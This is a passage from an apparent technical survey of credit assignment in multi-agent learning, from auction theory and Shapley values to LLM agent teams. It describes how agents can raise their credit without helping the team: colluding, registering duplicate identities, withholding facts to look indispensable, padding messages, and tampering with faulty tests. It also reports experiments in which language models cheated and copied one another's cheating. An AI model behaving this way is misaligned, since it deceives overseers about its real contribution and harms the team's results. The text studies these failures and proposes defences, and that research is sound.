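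Like Clarke's rule, a difference reward with absence as the default subtracts what the others would have without the agent. But Clarke's rule lets the others make a new best decision, while a difference reward holds their actions fixed. In the auction, holding the outcome fixed would leave the item unsold when the winner is removed. The winner's presence would then cost the other bidder nothing, so the winner would pay nothing and everyone would exaggerate their bids. The fixed outcome depends on the winner's own bid, which violates the condition that h not depend on it. When teammates act simultaneously, their actions don't depend on the agent's, so a designer can safely hold them fixed.

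Parkes notes that the two rules lead to the same equilibrium if the agents' actions are themselves reports and the team reward G is the sum of their values. When one report is deleted and the others stay fixed, the organiser chooses again, so re-optimising is already part of calculating G.

Parkes says that, from an economist's point of view, the designer of a software team has no incentive problem, because the designer already knows what everything is worth and can set each agent's payoff directly. The remaining problem is learning quickly from noisy payoffs, which economists had largely neglected. Parkes therefore combined the two approaches in a hybrid rule. The rule computes h using an average report in place of the agent's own, much as Wolpert and Tumer recommend a default close to the agent's average action.

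Parkes tested the hybrid on simple learners that bid for one item, averaging the results over 40 runs. Agents took longer to learn to bid honestly with h = 0, which amounts to a shared reward, than with either Clarke's rule or the hybrid. The hybrid did slightly better than Clarke's rule early in training with five bidders, and clearly better with three. It also did better in a congestion game with four or eight players. But values in the auction ranged from 0 to 1, and under the hybrid a winner who valued the item at 0.3 had to pay at least the average of 0.5. This is a drawback when the bidders are people, who might refuse to take part, but a designer's own software agents can't refuse.

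### When agents change their actions together

The guarantee of factored credit covers one agent changing its action at a time, not two agents changing theirs together. The table shows both rules applied to the three-site problem. Under Clarke's rule, the subtracted term is always 10 because a teammate left alone would go to A.

| Agents at | Team reward | Difference rewards | Clarke credit |
|---|---|---|---|
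| A and B | 14 | 10 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| C and C | 12 | 12 and 12 | 2 and 2 |
| A and A | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| B and B | 4 | 0 and 0 | −6 and −6 |

The joint actions (A, B) and (C, C) are equilibria under both reward rules. But with difference rewards, both agents prefer (C, C), even though the team earns less there. If they could agree to move together, they would switch to it from (A, B), the best joint action for the team.

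For any joint move, the change in an agent's credit is

change in G − change in hᵢ

When the agents move from A and B to C, G falls by 2. The value of G without the agent that was at A falls from 4 to 0, and the value without the agent that was at B falls from 10 to 0. Each agent's credit is G minus the value without it, so their credits rise by 2 and 8 respectively. Both credits rise because each agent's teammate has moved to a place where it can achieve nothing alone.

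In this setting, Clarke credit subtracts a constant h from the team reward, so no group of agents can raise its credit without raising the team reward. But subtracting a constant removes none of the noise that teammates' actions add to an agent's credit. A difference reward can cancel that noise only because its h depends on the teammates' actions, and that dependence also lets agents raise one another's credit without raising the team reward.

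Clarke's rule is also open to collusion when h depends on reports. Suppose two residents each value a new road at 3 and a third would lose 10. If all three report honestly, the road isn't built. If the first two each claim a value of 11, it is built. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have outweighed the objection. Each gains 3, and the group loses 4.

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) studies strong Nash equilibria, in which no group can change its actions together so that every member gains. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1959. With difference rewards, the only strong equilibrium of the three-site problem is for both agents to choose C.

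Bachrach and colleagues cite a theorem by Adrian Vetta about games with diminishing returns, where an agent adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one. If extra agents never do harm and each agent's payoff is at least its marginal contribution, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total. Difference rewards meet these conditions and, with diminishing returns, add up to no more than the team reward, as the argument requires.

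Site C violates diminishing returns because the first agent to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 12. Without diminishing returns, an ordinary equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. If site C yielded 1,000, agents at A and B would still have no reason to go there one at a time, and the team would stay at 14. Moving there together would help. Bachrach and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium still achieves at least half of the best total, but they define the total as the sum of the agents' payoffs. Difference rewards can add up to much more than the team reward, as they do at C. With n agents, adapting the proof to difference rewards guarantees only 1/n of the best team reward.

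The team reward can come close to this limit. Suppose ten agents can each work at a separate site that yields 10, or all meet at one site that yields 11 only if everyone is there. If they work separately, the team earns 100 and each agent's difference reward is 10. If they all meet, the team earns 11, and each agent's difference reward is also 11 because the whole yield depends on each of them. No group then gains by leaving, since each agent who left would get at most 10.

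Ordinary policy-gradient learners don't search for such moves, because each one adjusts the probabilities of its own actions and the term h drops out of its average update, as any baseline does. The risk is greater when agents can negotiate, or when a single optimiser searches for the joint policy with the highest sum of credits. In the three-site problem that sum is 24 at C and 14 at A and B, so the optimiser would choose C.

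### Counting as two agents

An agent might also gain by changing the apparent number of agents. At site A, two agents each receive a Shapley value of 5. If one of them registers twice, the rule divides the 10 equally among three identities, and that agent receives 6.67 for the same work.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of copying in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. Their main application is markets for training data, where a seller could offer the same data under several names. They prove that if returns diminish and copies add nothing, a player's total Shapley value never falls when it copies itself once. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches what the player would earn alone, which at site A is the whole 10. In their example with three players, one copy raises a player's total from 2 to 2.33.

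The Shapley value has been compared with the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all coalitions with equal weight. Under the Banzhaf value, an agent that adds one copy of itself receives the same total credit as before, and adding more copies reduces that total. Under difference rewards, an agent and its copies receive no credit, because removing any one of them leaves the team's reward unchanged. For example, if an agent alone at site A added a copy, its credit would fall from 10 to 0.

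Splitting has a different effect when the task needs every part. Suppose an agent at site C divides its work between two identities, both essential to the task. The table shows the agent's total credit with one identity and with two.

| Credit rule | Sharing site A with a teammate | Working with a teammate at site C |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 → 6.67 | 6 → 8 |
| Banzhaf value | 5 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
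| Difference reward | 0 → 0 | 12 → 24 |

The difference reward resists copying but is the most vulnerable of the three to splitting an essential job, because it gives the full 12 to each part. The Banzhaf value is unaffected in both cases, but its credits don't generally add up to the team reward. With three identities at site A, they total 7.5 instead of 10.

Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues prove in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2005) that no rule can avoid the problem if it distributes the whole reward and treats interchangeable agents alike. The site C column contains essentially their proof. Any such rule must give two essential agents 6 each and three essential agents 4 each, so an agent that splits in two raises its total reward from 6 to 8.

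Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues consider assigning credit to skills instead of agents, so that it no longer matters who holds which skill. But an agent may then gain by hiding a skill. In their example, a task worth 1 needs skill a together with either b or c. An agent that holds both b and c receives 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total. If it hides c, b becomes essential and the agent receives 1/2. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer, Yokoo and colleagues, 2008) later proposed a version of the Shapley value meant to withstand such manipulation.

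*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) bounds the gain from splitting when players' votes carry different weights. In a game with n players, a player that divides its weight between two identities can raise its Shapley value by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1). For two players this is 4/3, the increase in both columns of the table. A bad split can cut the value by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2, and Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general. The risk of a bad split and the difficulty of finding a good one offer little protection at site A, where any copy is profitable.

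In most of the experiments described so far, the designer fixes the number of agents, so none of them can split. An orchestrator that creates its own sub-agents can increase their number, and it would have a reason to add redundant ones if its reward were the sum of their Shapley values. The issue also arises when language models negotiate transfers of reward. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), self-interested agents use estimated Shapley values to agree on transfers. One agent must lose 1 by pulling a lever so that another can escape and gain 10. A transfer of 5.5 leaves each with 4.5, so both have a reason to cooperate. Hua and colleagues conclude that the method aligns incentives. But if the escaping agent could present itself as two essential participants, a three-way division of the net gain of 9 would give it 6.

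### Fair credit and the choice of method

The Shapley value can reward the wrong action even when nobody splits or colludes, as it does when it favours site A over site B. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that a much wider class of fair rules has this kind of flaw. The paper considers work that builds on other people's work, such as software, contracts and mathematical proofs. A creator chooses among several methods of obtaining the same result. The value v(S, x) is what the contributors in group S produce together if the creator uses method x. It is zero for an empty group and never falls when someone joins. The welfare of a method is its value with everyone included.

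A credit rule gives each person zero or more credit and may take into account methods the creator didn't choose. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether any such rule can satisfy three axioms and also lead the creator to choose the method with the highest welfare. The first two axioms are Shapley's. Efficiency applies to the welfare of the chosen method, and nullity (the null-player axiom) applies to people who add nothing under any method. The third axiom, submodularity, means that counting overlapping contributions together creates no extra credit.

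For two value functions v and w and a chosen method r, submodularity requires

φ(v ∨ w, r) + φ(v ∧ w, r) ≤ φ(v, r) + φ(w, r)

where φ is the list of credits, ∨ takes the larger of the two values for every group and method, and ∧ takes the smaller. Shapley's additivity axiom is stricter, so every additive rule satisfies this one.

The proof first shows that unchosen methods can't affect the credit. It splits v into two parts, one with only the values for the chosen method and the other with only the values for the remaining methods. Under the second part, the chosen method is worth nothing, so by efficiency everyone's credit is zero. The pointwise maximum of the two parts is v and the pointwise minimum is zero, so submodularity implies that nobody receives more credit under v than under the first part alone. By efficiency, the credits under v and under the first part have the same total, so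 they must be identical.

Two methods are then enough to produce a bad incentive. Suppose a programmer can use an existing library, which gives a product worth 1, or write new code, which gives a product worth 0.01. The value function attributes the first product entirely to the library's author and the second entirely to the programmer. Since the unchosen method doesn't count, nullity and efficiency give the programmer 0 for using the library and 0.01 for writing new code. The programmer therefore gets more credit for the method that produces less welfare, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number can bring the loss arbitrarily close to total. The same conflict arises when both products are worth 1, because the programmer gets 1 for writing new code and 0 for using the library. The rule favors the method for which no one else gets credit.

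The example works because the value function ignores the programmer's decision. Choosing the library is worth 0.99 more than the alternative, but the calculation takes that choice as given and assigns credit only for supplying the parts. A difference reward counts the decision. If the default action is writing new code, the programmer receives 0.99 for using the library and 0 for writing new code. When the programmer uses the library, its author also receives 1, because the product depends on the library. The credits then total 1.99 for a product worth 1, which violates efficiency, so the theorem doesn't apply to the difference reward.

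Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that a rule that drops submodularity can give the right incentive while keeping efficiency and nullity. Their rule divides the welfare equally among everyone who would add something under at least one method. The programmer and the author each receive half, so the programmer gets 0.5 for using the library and 0.005 for new code. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to scientific citations, which acknowledge earlier work without giving it a numerical weight.

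For training agents, this solution brings back the original problem, because each contributor receives the team reward divided by a fixed number, which is just as noisy, relative to its size, as the team reward itself. An equal division also gives contributors an incentive to split into several, since a programmer who counted as two contributors would receive two thirds.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use counterfactuals to define the game itself, as Doron-Arad and Mossel point out. The theorem takes as fixed what every group contributes to the chosen method and concerns whether other methods can change the credit. A designer could instead define a group's value as what it would have produced without the others. In the example, the programmer alone would have written new code worth 0.01, the author alone would have produced nothing, and together they produce 1. The programmer's Shapley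 value for using the library is then ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 1 = 0.505, far more than the 0.01 for new code. This definition corrects the incentive in this example but not in general, since the Shapley values in the three-site problem already use a game of this kind.

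## How a learning agent can raise its credit without helping the team

An agent's difference reward can rise because the team does better or because the subtracted score (what the team would earn without the agent) falls. Collusion takes several agents, and duplicate identities require a system that lets agents create them. But a single agent can also lower the subtracted score through its own earlier actions, through the way its teammates adapt to it during training, or through errors in the designer's estimate of that score.

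No one appears to have published an experiment that tests whether agents trained on counterfactual credit learn to raise it without helping the team. The evidence comes from calculations and from experiments with other kinds of reward.

### Becoming indispensable

Suppose a scout discovers a fact that its teammate needs. It can post the fact in the team's notes, or keep it and answer questions later. If the scout posts the fact, the team succeeds 90 per cent of the time, even if the scout then drops out. If it keeps the fact, the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the scout stays to answer questions, and 30 per cent if it drops out. A team that never had a scout would also succeed 30 per cent of the time.

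The table shows the scout's credit in percentage points. The Shapley values hold if the scout can't do the task alone, and the COMA values hold if the critic is accurate and the scout is equally likely to take either action.

| Credit | Posts the fact | Keeps the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 90 | 80 |
| Difference rewards, added up over the steps | 0 | 50 |
| Shapley value, scout absent from the later step only | 0 | 25 |
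| Difference reward, scout absent throughout | 60 | 50 |
| Shapley value, scout absent throughout | 30 | 25 |
| COMA | +5 | −5 |

Summed difference rewards favour withholding the fact, just as they favoured state Y in the earlier two-step example. The Shapley value has the same flaw if the designer removes the scout only from the later step. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that sabotage can't raise an agent's Shapley share because it shrinks the total to be divided. Here the total shrinks from 90 to 80, but the scout's share rises from 0 to 25. The paper's procedure handles this case correctly, but only because it reruns everything after the removed agent's first turn.

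Removal credit also rewards an agent for having no backup. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14, so each gets 0 credit. If two of them could no longer answer, the third agent's credit would rise to 14, although the team would earn no more than before.

The planner in SHARP has this incentive too, because its reward includes its workers' average removal credit. Suppose it can give two workers the same job, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent with one worker removed. It can also give each worker half the job, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent with one removed. The average removal credit is 0.1 for the duplicated job and 0.6 for the divided one. If the planner receives this average in full, and removing a worker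 never corrects a wrong answer, SHARP's weights give

duplicated job: 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.90

divided job: 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 1.26

The planner therefore earns more from the less reliable plan. The share of worker calls with positive credit rose in SHARP's experiments, but it would rise whether workers became more useful or plans included less backup.

Some systems let several agents propose answers and use only one of them. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyse a rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the system selects. Suppose two agents are both right, and the system selects the first agent's answer 80 per cent of the time. The first agent receives an average reward of 0.8 but adds nothing, because the second agent's answer would have done as well. They prove that the error in an agent's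 average update under this rule comes entirely from the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

All of these are calculations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies withholding information as strategic if it raises an agent's own payoff without improving the system's performance, but this definition doesn't show that training produces the behaviour. In the wildfire simulator, Moghaddasi's summed difference rewards could have encouraged agents to let fires grow, but these rewards still produced the lowest burn scores, so any harm from that incentive was smaller than the benefit of clearer credit.

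### When the incentive disappears

The incentive disappears if the subtracted amount is a valid baseline, meaning that in any given situation its average is the same whatever the agent does. COMA's baseline meets this condition, so COMA gives the scout more credit for posting the fact. Summed difference rewards don't meet it, because they subtract 90 from the scout's credit if it posted the fact and 30 if it didn't. Summed aristocrat utilities give the scout no incentive to keep the fact to itself, but only because on average they leave out later effects.

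An agent can therefore raise its credit without helping the team when a designer adds up differences as if they were ordinary rewards, when the agent can influence the counterfactual, or when an estimate with errors replaces the real reward. A baseline that meets the condition need not slow learning. When Ben-Gal and Tong trained nine agents, the agents learned faster with a removal-based signal of this kind than with the shared reward, and they tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found no clear difference between the signals.

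### Teammates that come to depend on an agent

Suppose a solver answers 60 per cent of questions correctly alone and 70 per cent with a planner's help. The planner's removal credit is 10 points. If the solver then trains only with plans, its solo score might fall to 40 per cent while the joint score stays at 70. The planner's credit rises to 30 points, although the team is no better. Every rule that compares the team with and without the agent has this problem, including Shapley values. Rerunning the whole episode without the planner doesn't help, because the solver has still had the same training.

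CCPO could make the dependence worse, because it gives the joint reward more weight in the Solver's training when the Thinker has been helping. This reduces the Solver's incentive to do well alone. If the Solver then does worse alone, the Thinker looks more helpful and the weight rises further. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tests without the Thinker show no sign of this problem for two of the three models.

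A policy gradient wouldn't normally teach an agent to cause this dependence deliberately, because each update treats the teammates' current policies as fixed. If training also subtracts the average credit for each question, as CCPO does, the extra 20 points drop out of the planner's update. They still matter when a designer compares agents by credit, for example to decide which to keep.

### Errors in the critic, the judge or the test

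An agent can also earn credit from errors in whatever scores its work. A critic trained on real returns eventually corrects its errors, but a reward model or an automated test doesn't, because its score is the reward.

Experiments have repeatedly found agents exploiting these errors in training, though not in training with counterfactual credit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model talked with a simulated patient for up to four replies, all of which received the same advantage. It exploited the reward model in the same ways as a model trained on single replies, so sharing the advantage across a conversation did not prevent the exploitation.

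In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on programming problems, using a test that submitted code could tamper with. When the prompt described how to tamper with the test, the models passed it more and more often, while their pass rate on a secure test stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

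Other models then copied the cheating. After reading ten submissions from one of the cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 per cent of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4 per cent. Orchestrators could also start to favour cheating agents when assigning tasks.

A difference reward based on the faulty test would make this worse at first. If a program passes only because one agent cheated, removing that agent lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so the agent gets full credit for cheating. Once a teammate has copied the cheat, removing either agent alone leaves the reward at 1, so both get 0 credit and the cheating is neither rewarded nor detected.

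Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with fixed models in which 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Adding an AI reviewer helped only partly. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

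### Padding and splitting messages

Credit for individual messages can reward an agent for sending more of them. Suppose a fact raises the team's chance of success from 20 to 80 per cent, and an agent sends it in two halves that are useless separately. Deleting either half lowers the chance by 60 points, so the two removal credits add up to 120 points instead of 60. Credit based on the change in expected reward after each message, as in the sequential aristocrat utility, doesn't have this problem:

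(20 − 20) + (80 − 20) = 60

Some models learn to pad their answers when they are trained with a score for each step. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a single language model that was trained on the sum of its step scores and learned to write only "thinking" steps without solving the problem. The paper proposes using the lowest score among the current and later steps instead, because adding a step can't raise a minimum. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps and became no more accurate.

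Zhang's survey of orchestration traces lists five ways language-model teams exploit their rewards. According to Zhang, published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two.

| What the agents do | Reward that encourages it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Start sub-agents that do no useful work | Bonus for working in parallel | Bonus for finished subtasks |
| Contribute little | Shared team reward | Credit by removal |
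| Lengthen their messages | A judge's score for each message | Reward for resolving the question |
| Make redundant tool calls | Reward for each successful call | Reward that depends on the task's outcome |
| Drift together with the judge | A judge from the same model family | Training the judge on formally checked proofs |

None of these involves manipulating a counterfactual, and Zhang treats removal credit as a remedy for one of them. However, Zhang warns that combining several kinds of credit can count the same contribution twice. For example, a decisive message could earn credit both for itself and for the orchestrator that requested it. Zhang found no method that divides the team reward among these kinds of credit without overlap.

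Rewarding parallel work doesn't always lead to padding. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which rewards a single model for reasoning in parallel, reports no clear evidence that the model created redundant branches. The reward for speed was small and capped, and each run was limited to 40,000 tokens.

The nearest thing to a test for manipulation under message credit comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. In their training task, each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the best option. Their method, CoSIR, scores a message by how much it reduces the team's surprisal:

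surprisal = −Σⱼ log₂ P(correct option | what agent j knows)

A rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits. The statements in a message share its value, so splitting a statement doesn't increase the total. Each statement carries a penalty of 0.01, and a fabricated rating carries a further penalty of 0.04. Repeating what everyone knows earns nothing, and a lucky guess earns no positive credit.

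CoSIR also gives credit for requests, which could count the same information twice. Early in a discussion, an agent that asks for the two-bit rating earns a reward of up to 2, and the agent that answers still earns credit for its statement. Agents that maximised the sum of these rewards would do better to wait until asked for the rating than to share it immediately. CoSIR avoids this incentive by training each part of a message on its own immediate reward.

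After training, the researchers tested three models on new tasks and looked for common teamwork failures. On three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents withheld information barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.7 per cent, and the share in which they repeated steps went from 85.1 to 85.6 per cent. These tests would reveal habits that carried over from training, but not manipulation that occurred only while the agents were earning credit for their messages.

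### Moral hazard and CREDIT

Economists use the term moral hazard for situations where people avoid costly effort because others can't observe it and receive most of the benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to test this in language models. Each of two agents must choose among options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by giving up a small local task and paying for a query. It can then post a warning. The score is

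0.35 · (share of local tasks solved) + 0.15 · (share of correct choices) + 0.50 · (1 if all choices are correct) − 0.10 · (share of agents that queried)

In one experiment, Malenfant varied the query cost k and the share α of the team's payoff that went to the agent making the query. A query pays for that agent only if

α > 0.35 + k

Below this threshold, the query still benefits the team. In 3,015 decisions per model, GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point differed from the threshold by 0.013 on average, Nemotron-3 Ultra's by 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.030. However, Opus queried in 46.3 per cent of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9 per cent. Only some models therefore follow their private payoff closely at the team's expense. Malenfant told the models what the payoffs were, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn from credit.

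Malenfant also used an automatic method, GEPA, to improve the agents' prompts. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of agents that queried fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts encoded this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

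CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative, gives credit for queries that change the outcome. It creates four versions of each game with identical text but different hidden options, so no fixed rule based on the text works in all of them. It then replays each version with and without the query:

value of query = score with query − best score without it

If both agents query and choose correctly, the score is 0.55. If one of them does its local task instead and its uninformed teammate chooses wrongly, the score is 0.20, so the query adds 0.35. If the teammate guesses correctly, the score is 0.775, so the query subtracts 0.225.

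CREDIT uses the lowest value among the four versions and replaces negative values with zero. Under this strict standard, the query earns no credit even though it is worth about 0.06 on average, because an uninformed teammate that always picks the highest-valued option is right in half of the versions. CREDIT therefore also scores prompts for intermediate progress, such as using warnings properly.

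With CREDIT, Muse's teams queried every time and succeeded in all three variants of the game. Teams using a smaller model, OLMo-7B, succeeded in the original game 42.2 per cent of the time with CREDIT and 2.9 per cent with GEPA. But the prompts also encouraged useless queries. Opus queried every time in all three variants, while replay showed that querying helped in 100 per cent of cases in the original game, 25 per cent without the regularity and none with the regularity reversed. Without an optimised prompt, Opus had queried in only 0.3 per cent of cases in the reversed game, and its teams always succeeded. CREDIT changes prompts, not model weights, so these results don't show whether reinforcement learning would produce the same habit.

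### Defences

Removing the agent from the whole episode gives the scout the right incentive, but requires a full rerun for each agent. The rerun also soon diverges from the original episode, which adds noise.

When teammates have become dependent on an agent, a designer could instead rerun the task without that agent, using copies of the teammates from before training. In the earlier example, the old solver scores 60 per cent alone, so the planner's credit stays at 10 points instead of rising to 30. But this method gives the planner too much credit if the solver's own skill improves. If the solver reaches 75 per cent alone and the pair reaches 85, the planner gets 25 points instead of 10. Comparing against a fresh solver trained for the same time without the planner would avoid both errors, but would require another training run for each agent.

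Designers can also use replay to audit credit. If an agent's credit rises while the team reward stays flat, the subtracted score must have fallen, and reruns can show why. The audit needs a test that is harder to game than the one used in training, or agents that cheated in training will pass it too. It may also need many runs. In the scout example, it takes about 100 runs of each behaviour for the team's success rates of 90 and 80 per cent to differ by two standard errors.

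A simpler defence is to mix the team reward into the credit:

λ · G + (1 − λ) · D

Keeping the fact costs the team 10 points and raises the scout's summed difference rewards by 50. The scout therefore prefers to post the fact only if

10λ > 50(1 − λ)

which requires λ to be above 5/6. SHARP weights the team reward and the removal credit equally, which is why the planner in the example still preferred the less reliable plan. A higher weight on the team reward brings back the noise that difference rewards remove. In the earlier team of 101 agents, a weight of 5/6 would restore five sixths of the noise from teammates, with a standard deviation of 4.2 instead of 5.
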